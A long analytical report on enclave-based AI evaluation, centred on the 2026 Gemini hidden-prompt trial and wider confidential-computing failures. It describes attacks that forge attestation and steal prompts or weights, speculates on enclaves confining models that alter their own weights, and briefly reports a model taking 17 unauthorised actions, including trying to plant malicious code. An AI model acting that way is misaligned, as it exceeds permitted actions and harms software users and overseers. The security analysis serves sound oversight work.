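Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, even though the design was meant to make such central services unnecessary and AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google.

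Trask and colleagues present the design with more confidence than the trial supports. They write that every layer of the software comes from public source code and is reproducible, and acknowledge only in their closing discussion that this was not true of the trial. Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they mention none of the three shortfalls in their announcement.

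### When the model owner also runs the cloud

The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider would have to collude with a chip manufacturer to break them. That argument is most reassuring when the cloud provider has no stake in the data. In 2024, Anthropic acted as the model owner, using OpenAI's public GPT-2, and Microsoft ran the cloud. In 2026, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the unexamined code, built the operating system and vouched for the result.

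| How prompts might reach Google | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Google's ordinary API records them | The prompts did not go through the API |
| Someone at Google Cloud reads the machine's memory | Encryption by Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware |
| Google's closed code sends them out | Google's assurance, for the parts AVERI could not inspect |
| The operating system differs from its published source | Outside validation of the build process |
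| Google's attestation service approves the wrong software | Google's assurance |

Google would not have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help for the last three. For example, the attestation report could still have been genuine if Google's closed code had contained an instruction to copy prompts.

There is no sign that Google did anything like this. It would have risked a scandal to obtain some prompts for an old, inexpensive model. Accidents are a more realistic concern. The trial guarded against the most obvious one by keeping the prompts out of Google's normal systems, but others remained possible. Commercial server software often sends error messages to a central monitoring system, and these can contain the text that caused the error. Google's engineers presumably disabled any such reporting, but AVERI could not verify this because the code was closed.

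The participants went ahead mainly because rewriting the model's software would have been too much work for a pilot, and they describe the remaining problems as matters for future work. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the set-up, but they do not explain why it found the risk acceptable. They also do not say whether Singapore's institute received the same warning, although one of its staff is a co-author.

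AVERI's decision was reasonable for a first trial. The prompts were valuable but replaceable, and the alternative was to send them through an API in readable form. Isaac and colleagues say the method will be particularly important in government tests and cybersecurity. A government whose questions drew on classified knowledge of weapons would face a different decision, because a single leak could do lasting damage. In such a test, an evaluator should at least insist on checking the chip makers' signatures without Google's services.

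Moving the test to another company's cloud would separate the roles again, but Google would have to put its weights in a competitor's data centre and trust that competitor not to tamper with the hardware. Recent attacks on enclaves have made that risk more serious. Google's preference for its own cloud is understandable, but it leaves the evaluator in a weaker position.

An evaluator could also look for leaks afterwards. Miller describes a 2026 campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and a company that routes prompts to many providers disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. AVERI could invent a chemical supplier, mention it in several hidden prompts and ask later Gemini models about it. If a model recognised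 the name, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but a failure to recognise it would prove little, since models forget much of what they see in training. Trask and colleagues do not mention planted markers of this kind.

### A published method without a published score

Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical report for "our methodology and findings", but the report contains no findings about Gemini's safety. It doesn't include a score, the number of prompts or any example replies. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative observations and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's summary of an account by AVERI's head of executive operations, Carly Tryens. Singapore's results are not public either.

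The participants may have had good reasons for this. The aim was to test the method, a score from a small sample could mislead people, and examples of successful attacks could help others repeat them. The confidential report also let Google learn from a test it could not see, but the report had to be written carefully because a detailed account of a failure could reveal the prompt that caused it.

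But the public cannot use unpublished results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website, is part of a series on good practice by an international network of evaluators that includes Singapore's institute. It recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. AVERI could have met much of this standard without revealing any prompts by publishing the number of prompts in each category, the grading rules and the share of replies that broke them.

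The trial also produced no public measurements of its performance. Trask and colleagues repeat the earlier figure of less than 5% for computing overhead, although Wang and colleagues had found much larger losses on an H100 with Intel TDX, the combination Google used. Trask and colleagues do not say how many hours or weeks the legal agreements and code review took, though they call these the main bottleneck. That figure would be among the most useful in the report for another evaluator deciding whether to try the method.

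### A small model from 2025

Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to 17 June 2025, fourteen months before the announcement. At its full release, Google called it the fastest and cheapest Gemini 2.5 model. A user's complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*, shows that developers were already using a successor by August 2026. Another forum post, *Benchmark*, gives 16 October 2026 as the retirement date of the related Gemini 2.5 Flash.

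"Frontier class" is therefore a generous description. The model was still a far more serious test than GPT-2, because Google sells access to it and has never released its weights. If Google runs its newer models with the same software, that software may have been more sensitive than the weights, which would help explain why so much of the software stayed closed.

The model's small size made the trial much easier. An 80-gigabyte processor can hold at most about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, so a model with trillions of parameters would need many enclaves working as a single system. Trask and colleagues name combining enclaves in this way as their next step, along with the deferred execution they were already developing in 2024.

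They also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during dangerous tests. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or tried to change the software confining it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. An ordinary attestation report would not do this, because it records what was present when the enclave started. Halting the machine would require an additional system that keeps checking the software as it runs and shuts it down after a change, and that the model could not interfere with.

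### The terms "double-blind" and "world's first"

The participants use "double-blind" to mean that Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the weights. In a double-blind drug trial, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug. Here, everyone knew that AVERI was testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so although keeping both sides' information confidential is an achievement, it does not protect against the bias that blinding usually prevents.

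AVERI's staff graded the replies knowing whose model had produced them. A grader who expects Google's models to be safe might judge a borderline answer too leniently, and one who distrusts Google might judge it too harshly. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* describes a comparison that was blind in the ordinary sense, because the raters did not know which model was which. AVERI could add this protection by mixing Gemini's replies with those of other models and removing the labels before grading.

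The claim to be first also depends on its qualifications. *Attestable Audits* (2025) had already set out a design for running safety benchmarks in enclaves that outsiders can verify. OpenMined had tried the procedure with Anthropic in 2024, and Trask and colleagues themselves cite a medical project that evaluated encrypted imaging models in Google's Confidential Space. The Gemini evaluations were new in combining one organisation's proprietary language model with another's closed benchmark.

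### AVERI's independence

AVERI is a US nonprofit that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded in 2025. It launched publicly in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". A successful pilot with Google helps that cause, so AVERI had an interest in the method working, whatever the results for Gemini.

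AVERI takes no cash from the leading AI developers but accepts credits to use their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). MINT Research lists Google DeepMind among the donors of credits. When someone asked on X whether DeepMind had paid for the evaluation, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". He suggested that a common industry fund could support auditing on a larger scale, or that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

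This policy is stricter than that of financial auditors, who routinely take fees from the companies they audit. But credits are worth money, and an evaluator that relies on them would be worse off if a developer withdrew them. AVERI could reduce the problem by publishing how much each company gives.

The other participants also had ties to Google. OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders, although it says a multi-year commitment from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving carried the work through to this trial. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists AVERI, Google and Google DeepMind among the organisations in its working group on AI risk. AVERI's representatives helped that group define the hazards and what counts as a violation. Google therefore belonged to the group that set the standard for marking the reserve prompts, though this does not mean that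 it saw them. Many industries write their safety standards this way, but Google's involvement is a good reason to publish the marking rules.

### Secrecy and validity

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret ensures that the developer has not trained on those exact questions, but the questions may still not cover the ways people actually misuse the model. If a benchmark asks only crude questions, such as a direct request for a bomb recipe, a model can pass by refusing anything that contains the word "bomb", even if it would answer a slightly subtler request.

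Developers can also prepare for AILuminate without any leak, since 12,000 practice prompts are public. A company could train its model on them until it handles similar requests well. Testing with the reserve prompts would show whether this carried over to new wording, but they come from the same benchmark and cover much the same hazards, while a real attacker may try something quite different.

The grading matters as much as the prompts. MLCommons cites work by Google's Sol Messing, a co-author of the 2026 trial, who found that disagreement between evaluators over individual items accounts for 44% to 61% of the total variance in safety measurements. MLCommons normally uses AI models as judges in its benchmark, and warns that they struggle with ambiguous or culturally specific prompts, which are often the most important ones. AVERI's human graders may have handled these prompts better, but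 outsiders cannot tell without the grading rules or a figure for how often two graders agreed.

A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an evaluator sends 100 hidden prompts and the model gives no dangerous replies, the true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

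Finally, the evaluator has to know that it tested the model the public uses. Google chose which weights to load, and AVERI could not look at them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page on verifying AI systems, notes that attestation can prove that the expected model is running, if one trusts the hardware's designer and manufacturer. Google would have to commit to a fingerprint of the weights and show that its public service uses the same ones. According to the page, Anthropic has promised a prototype that would do part of this by signing a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

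Until something like that exists, AVERI could run a rougher check by sending a few hundred of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and Google's ordinary API and comparing the replies. The replies would not match word for word, because models generate text partly at random, but a large difference in refusal rates would suggest that the two were not the same model. Trask and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

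## Security failures in confidential computing, 2025 and 2026

The published accounts of the 2024 and 2026 evaluations mention no attack on the enclaves. But everyone involved wanted the trials to succeed, so they are weak evidence of how well an enclave would resist an attacker. Since 2025, better evidence has come from researchers who extracted secret keys from the hardware and auditors who found serious faults in software that runs inside enclaves. By planting secrets, HD Moore has also revealed thefts of prompts from AI hosting companies.

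### Keys taken from the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.) They put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The parts cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD encrypt this traffic, but SC Media reports that their encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted pattern. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys from Intel TDX, which protected the Gemini evaluation, and AMD SEV-SNP, which protected the 2024 test.

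The most valuable of these keys sign attestation reports. Anyone who holds one can forge a report stating that approved software is running in an enclave when it is running on an unprotected machine. The researchers took some of the keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status", so installing the latest updates did not prevent the attack. They also used the keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors. Even if the H100's own memory is as secure as NVIDIA believes, an attacker can use a key stolen from the Intel or AMD processor beside it.

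With a forged report, whoever runs the machine could read the prompts, copy the weights or swap in a better-behaved model, and the evaluator's check would still pass. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access, so the danger depends on who houses the server. In Google's data centre, the people best placed to try it work for Google, which already has the weights, so the risk there would be to the prompts and the truth of the result. If another company houses the machine, as Microsoft did in 2024, its staff could try to steal the weights too. An evaluator who housed the machine could do the same, and the $1,000 cost is very low compared with the value of a leading model.

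TEE.fail was the latest of three new physical attacks, according to Wombatech (2025), which contrasts them with the products' assurances that data stay private even if an attacker has taken over the server's operating system, which is a software attack. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail, SC Media reports, and both companies treat physical attacks as outside what the products are meant to withstand. Their position is defensible, but customers could easily miss the distinction between software and physical attacks. Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *TEE.fail*, describes enclaves as a way for people to put less trust in remote servers they do not control, but the owner of a remote server can usually physically open it.

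Some attacks on the hardware need no physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying encrypted data. It also lists a flaw Google found in February 2025 that let AMD processors accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a chip. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but an evaluator benefits only if it refuses to use machines without the update.

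Physical attacks on existing chips have no complete remedy. A verifier can accept reports only from an agreed list of processors, which stops an attacker from buying a server, extracting its key and using that key to impersonate the real machine. Meta added controls of this kind to WhatsApp's private AI service after the security firm Trail of Bits examined it. The list does not protect against tampering with a listed processor, for which the parties would need guards, cameras or an inspector they both trust.

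### Faulty software inside the enclave

Meta built the WhatsApp service so that an AI model could summarise people's encrypted messages without Meta being able to read them. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential graphics processors, the same combination as the 2024 test. In an audit that became public in April 2026, Trail of Bits found 28 issues, including eight of high severity.

Two of the faults that Trail of Bits describes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concerned data that the fingerprint left out. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, and a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to make the enclave run other code. The fingerprint also left out the description of available hardware that the host machine gives the enclave at startup. A malicious host could have falsified this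 description to gain access to protected memory. In both cases the attestation report would still have looked valid.

Meta now checks the settings strictly, and its start-up software verifies the hardware description. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons in the published report.

Trail of Bits concludes that the idea of an enclave is sound and that the errors lay in how Meta built and deployed the system. It also expects other teams to repeat these errors. Meta has far more money and security staff than a nonprofit evaluator, yet its first design contained eight serious weaknesses. A pilot evaluation probably contains some too, unless someone has paid for a comparable audit.

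In November 2026 an intruder attacked NEAR AI, which sells access to models running in enclaves, by exploiting a fault in SGLang, the open-source program that served the models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder ran code on one server and could have seen customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories and other data from 18 AI agents running outside the enclaves.

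Miller traces the break-in to two mistakes. NEAR AI had not set a password on some of SGLang's control functions, and a bug in its own software let outsiders reach them. The code and configuration were public, and a company called teemoon had been reviewing every release since July. It noted the missing password in August but did not find the flaws that the intruder later combined. An evaluator who had rebuilt the software and compared fingerprints would also have missed the hole, because the published source contained it. Miller says that only one professional audit, in 2025, has covered any of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and similar companies use for this purpose.

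An enclave for a single evaluation is less exposed to attack than a commercial service because it can refuse connections from everyone except the two parties, and it shuts down after the run. But either party may be an attacker. A hostile evaluator could include, among the thousands of inputs it sends to the model server, some that exploit a flaw in the server and copy out the weights. A developer could exploit a flaw in the evaluation software to obtain the prompts or alter the score, which would be easier if the evaluator had agreed to run code it could not read, as AVERI did.

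The best remedies are to have the code professionally audited and to keep it small. Blocking all outgoing traffic except the agreed results also limits the damage, because an attacker who gets inside then has few ways to send anything out.

### Checks that users skip or delegate

A signed report protects users only if their software checks it properly. Trail of Bits found two mistakes in how WhatsApp's app checked these reports. The app accepted the version number reported by the firmware, which compromised firmware could falsify, without comparing it with AMD's signed certificate. The reports also contained no fresh random value from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate the service. Meta corrected both mistakes.

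The problem of skipped checks became more public on 19 November 2026, when HD Moore published *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). It reports that his company, Dragos, had planted decoy secrets in two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so Dragos could trace any use of them to a single prompt.

Dragos found that attackers had broken into three hosting companies, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the company had rejected before any model ran. This suggests that the thief was copying traffic where it entered the company's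 systems. An enclave cannot protect a prompt from being copied there unless the sender encrypts it so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, removed three of those companies from its platform. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three but links to security notices from Novita, Together and Phala. Phala runs models only in enclaves. Miller says that Phala's breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard that the enclave did not protect. He believes the enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An independent developer had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in a development mode.

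Phala had suffered another breach five months earlier. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management system to change other customers' protected machines. A customer who had checked a machine's fingerprint only once, at the start, might not have noticed the change.

Three cases are too few to settle whether companies that use enclaves are safer than others. Miller observes that these companies are overrepresented among those OpenRouter removed, even though they handle at most 0.5% of its traffic. But attackers break into companies, so the more relevant figure is the share of hosting companies that use enclaves, which he does not give.

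Dragos has not named the breached companies. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named those it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller's list of Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala is based on a post on X. Together is not on that list but published a notice about prompts that leaked in June and July, so the breached companies and the removed companies may not be the same three. Nobody has publicly identified the thieves, although one of them seems to have broken into two of the companies.

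Venice resells access to enclave-based models and advertises end-to-end encryption. But a researcher known as KTibow found that Venice's own server could replace the key that encrypts the model's answers, so an insider could have read them without a break-in. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

In an evaluation, the party that runs the machine or performs the check for everyone else is the most likely to benefit when others skip or delegate the check. Google did both in the Gemini trial, which put AVERI's prompts and the accuracy of its result at risk. If an evaluator ran the machine and the developer skipped the check, the developer's weights would be at risk. Skipped and delegated checks are the easiest kind of failure to prevent, because each party can run its own verification software, set it to send nothing if the check fails, and repeat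 the check during a long test.

### How enclaves compare with contracts and no-logging promises

Without an enclave, most evaluators would send their prompts through an API and rely on a contract or a promise not to keep them. The decoy campaign also tested such promises, because some of the stolen requests were marked "Zero Data Retention", which is supposed to mean that the host does not store the prompt. OpenRouter withdrew that status from 125 endpoints, each one company's entry point for a particular model, though it acted against some only as a precaution (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

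A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos does not name opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened them for about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention, so the marking seems to have made no difference. Someone posted the link from one prompt in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. The people in the chat may have been staff investigating Dragos's warning, but Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so someone still had the full prompt.

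The Chinese developer MiniMax answered OpenRouter's findings on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), it said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and visited some of them. It has since switched the system off for those requests and deleted the links, and it found no sign that prompts had reached third parties. A security team could set up such monitoring in good faith and still break a promise made by another part of the company. If the planted links had been test questions, the evaluator could no longer have treated them as secret.

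Dragos also found people selling cheap model access on a marketplace and reading the traffic that passed through. One routing company had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to that marketplace without telling the customers.

An evaluator with a signed agreement with Google is in a much stronger position than someone who ticks a privacy setting on a cheap hosting service, because Google has a reputation to protect and the evaluator could sue. The campaign is therefore better evidence about the market for cheap AI hosting than about the leading developers. But even a contract with a leading developer does not stop an intruder, and an evaluator cannot enforce it over a leak that neither side has noticed.

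| What might go wrong | With a contract or no-logging promise | With an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The company's ordinary systems record the prompts | Breaks the agreement, but the evaluator may never find out | Prevented, if the evaluator can inspect the code and checks the attestation |
| An intruder breaks into the company | No protection | Protected, unless the intruder gets code running inside |
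| Someone tampers with the server's hardware | Breaks the agreement, but is hard to detect | Little protection on current chips |
| The company tests a different model from the one it sells | Breaks the agreement, but is hard to detect | Detectable only if the parties also compare fingerprints of the weights |

For an evaluator, an enclave with some unchecked parts is better than the developer's promise alone, because it blocks routine logging and makes most intrusions harder. It works best with a contract that covers the risks the technology cannot prevent. The developer could promise not to tamper with the hardware, guarantee that its closed code does not copy the prompts, and agree to report any breach within days.

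The developer's realistic alternative to an enclave is to keep its weights on its own servers and offer an API. Compared with that, an enclave in the developer's own data centre adds little risk to the weights, but it leaves the evaluator's prompts exposed to a physical attack. A government with classified test questions would need a site that both it and the developer could inspect, or would have to leave those questions out.

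## Who has adopted the infrastructure, and what governs its use

By December 2026, outside researchers had used PySyft on the confidential data or models of three companies (LinkedIn, Dailymotion and Google), each time in a trial. There is no public evidence that any platform or AI developer uses PySyft for routine audits, with the system kept running and new researchers able to apply every year.

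### After the first phase of the Christchurch Call initiative

In February 2025, OpenMined presented the Call's algorithms initiative at the AI Action Summit in Paris as "A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency". The Paris Peace Forum's project summary describes the first phase as a success. Its only statement about later phases is that participants "would like to scale the project into a global research network". The summary names no new platform, funder or date, and no second phase has since produced public results.

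Anyone can install PySyft for free, but a second phase would need companies willing to give access to their logs and someone to pay for the specialists who helped LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

### Reddit, Meta and the list of users

Reddit may have come closest to regular use. OpenMined agreed to help build secure environments where academics could analyse Reddit data, and its post *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* described the work as in its "early stages". A later OpenMined post, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reports that dozens of researchers had joined a test version and were studying subjects such as political conversation across party lines, health information and the detection of AI-generated content.

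The later post also describes plans for an outside review board from the research community to approve data requests. This would be a significant change from the 2023 audits, in which each company decided what researchers could run. Neither post mentions whether the board ever met or whether the researchers use PySyft. Reddit's programme may also involve mostly public posts, which are much less sensitive than a log of what people watched.

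The evidence for Meta is weaker. OpenMined lists Meta among the companies with which it has had "real-world pilots and partnerships", and thanks "Meta/PyTorch" for early funding. The team behind PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta created, announced funding for OpenMined's volunteers and a collaboration between PySyft and CrypTen, a tool for computing on encrypted data. This helped programmers write privacy software but gave nobody access to Facebook's or Instagram's records. No published account describes an outsider querying Meta's data through PySyft.

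In a public registry of open-source software, OpenMined lists the United Nations, the US Census Bureau and the national statistics offices of Brazil, Uruguay and Italy among PySyft's users. The registry notes that owners supply this information. A listing may indicate very little use, since the list also includes the UK AI Safety Institute, whose one documented use was the 2024 test with five rows of public data.

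OpenMined offers American academics PySyft, computing credits and training through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot programme. One project on OpenMined's website is about why students stay in education or drop out. Work like this could improve the software, but the institutions that hold such data are usually not the subject of the research and have less reason to resist it than a company facing an audit.

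| Organisation | What the public record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Dailymotion | Outsiders queried real logs | Trial completed in 2023 |
| Anthropic and the UK institute | Joint test with public assets | Rehearsal completed in 2024 |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute | Hidden prompts on a proprietary model | Trial completed in 2026 |
| Twitter | Work on synthetic data | No known outside query of real data |
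| Reddit | Dozens of researchers in a test programme | Use of PySyft unconfirmed |
| Meta | Funding, and a place on OpenMined's list of partners | No trial described |
| UN, US Census Bureau and statistics offices | OpenMined lists them as users | Extent of use unclear |

### Looking inside a model without taking it

Other groups have been working on the same problem with different software. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a way for auditors to study a model's internal workings inside an enclave. The 2024 and 2026 tests only involved sending questions to a model and collecting its answers.

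Under Pour Demain's design, an auditor could record a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. The auditor could also alter those numbers to see how the answer changes, or trace which of the model's specialised parts handle a given input. The weights would stay in the enclave, and the system would restrict and monitor what the auditor took out. Those restrictions are essential because activations reveal far more about a model than its answers do, and an auditor who could export them freely might learn enough to help a competitor.

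*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of the idea on the platform of Tinfoil, a company that rents out enclaves. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight NVIDIA H200 processors. The Gemini trial had used only one processor. Pour Demain recorded the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute.

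Running in the enclave made the work 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model on similar hardware. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the difference to how the main processor sends instructions to the graphics processors. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations. Normally the software saves the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The recording tool needs to run its own code between layers, so it has to turn off the replay and send every instruction separately. In an enclave, the traffic between the two kinds of processor is encrypted, which adds a small delay to each crossing.

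They tested this explanation by turning off the replay without using the recording tool. The enclave still slowed the work by 33%, so the tool accounted for only a few percentage points of the slowdown.

Their timings also show that the enclave added less delay than turning off the replay. In one set of measurements, a task took 0.445 seconds with the replay on and no enclave. This rose to 1.589 seconds with the replay off, and to 2.168 seconds when the enclave and the recording tool were added. An auditor looking inside a model this way would therefore wait almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the replay on for every layer the auditor is not examining, which would reduce both delays.

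This engineering test weakens the argument that enclaves can handle only small models. But the account comes from the company selling the enclaves, and GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so no developer had to trust the system with secret weights.

MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on hospitals' own records, brings models to the hospitals because the records are harder to move. This creates a risk that somebody will copy the models, so MedPerf has tested encrypted imaging models in Google's Confidential Space. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals has a commercial reason to accept such a test, because buyers want to know that the model works on their patients. Social media companies lack this incentive, since letting a researcher study their recommendations brings them no new customers.

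### Confidential inference at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies may install enclaves for customers rather than for auditors. A law firm or a bank might pay extra for a model that can read its documents without the model's owner seeing them. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, known as private or confidential inference. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already published papers on the idea.

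AVERI used an enclave in much the same way when it tested Gemini. If OpenAI sold this as an ordinary product, an evaluator could hide its questions without negotiating a special project. The evaluator would also be testing the service the public uses, leaving less doubt about whether the company had supplied a different model for the test. Paying customers would give the company a reason to fund security audits of the software, and no pilot evaluation is known to have had such an audit.

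Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would still need OpenAI's help. They often want to test a model with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do if someone bypassed them. A commercial service would presumably keep the safeguards on. Customers also would not get access to activations or a say in what code the company runs. OpenAI was only testing the service in November, so evaluators cannot yet rely on it.

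### Who pays

PySyft is free because others have paid for it. Besides Coefficient Giving and Google, OpenMined thanks the Christchurch Call, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for their support, but does not give the amounts.

The people involved are few and closely connected. Beers and Toner wrote one of the more favourable assessments of PySyft at the Georgetown centre. OpenMined thanks Toner for helping to guide the project, along with AVERI's Miles Brundage and Google's William Isaac, who co-wrote the announcement of the Gemini trial. This is common with a new technology, since few other people know enough to work on it, but it means the method has had little scrutiny from people with no stake in its success.

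Each trial also takes staff time at the company being studied. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering teams, but nobody has published what their work cost. The company pays for this work, while most of the benefit goes to the public and to the evaluator, whose questions stay secret. A good result might help the company's reputation a little, but a bad one could seriously damage it. Without a law or pressure from customers, a company has good financial reasons to stop after one trial.

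AVERI took no payment for testing Gemini and relies on donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that relying on donations does not establish that an evaluator is independent. He writes that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations, and staff who move between the evaluators and the industry.

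### What the laws and codes require

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the strongest requirement on social media platforms. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government review, notes that the act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Article 40 covers research into "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content. A study of how algorithms spread terrorist videos could therefore qualify even if the platform had not volunteered for it.

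The act permits remote querying but does not require it. If a platform believes a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, it can ask the regulator to amend it, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. PySyft could be that alternative. OpenMined saw the opportunity, and its *Remote Data Science* page links to its comments on the draft rules for data access. Researchers might still prefer a copy of the data, which they could explore freely without approval for each query. Platforms could use remote queries to satisfy the law while giving researchers less access than they would otherwise have had.

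Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research. The code does not specify how to provide that access, so a developer could use an enclave, an API or a desk in its office, as long as regulators accept the access as adequate.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. AVERI supported the bill.

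The Illinois law does not mention enclaves either, and it may create less demand for them than it appears to. It requires audits of compliance, and an auditor can check whether a company followed its safety procedures by reading internal documents and interviewing staff, perhaps without ever needing to hide a test question. Demand would be greater if auditors had to repeat a company's safety tests themselves. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI complains that such rules require security and privacy but give little detail on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring "deep, secure access".

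None of the three rules requires companies to use PySyft or anything like it. This is probably wise for now, because researchers have found faults in enclaves since 2025. A law that named a particular technology could also lock in a weak version of it. But lawmakers could specify what the technology must achieve, for example by requiring developers to let government evaluators test a model without revealing their questions.

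### When a company declines

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, cannot force a company to submit a model. Its access depends on agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to an admiring account of its work published in August 2026 by CEPA, a think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

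On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations in the United States. The model is for cybersecurity and biology research and has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models. Anthropic had not given it to the UK AI Security Institute beforehand. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. The institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week.

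A lack of technical means does not explain the decision. Anthropic and the institute had rehearsed a test in an enclave two years earlier and had since worked together far more closely. Ticong (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received unreleased versions of its models and internal security information.

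Anthropic did not explain the decision in detail. It wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

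According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the report. A US official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with the institute's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless the US had already finished its own review of that model.

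The White House's request is the most likely explanation for Mythos 5.1 too, but neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed it. Ticong points to another possible reason. In July the institute tested the previous model, Mythos 5, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Across 122 runs it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests. The institute was able to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations, so the restriction alone does not explain why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently.

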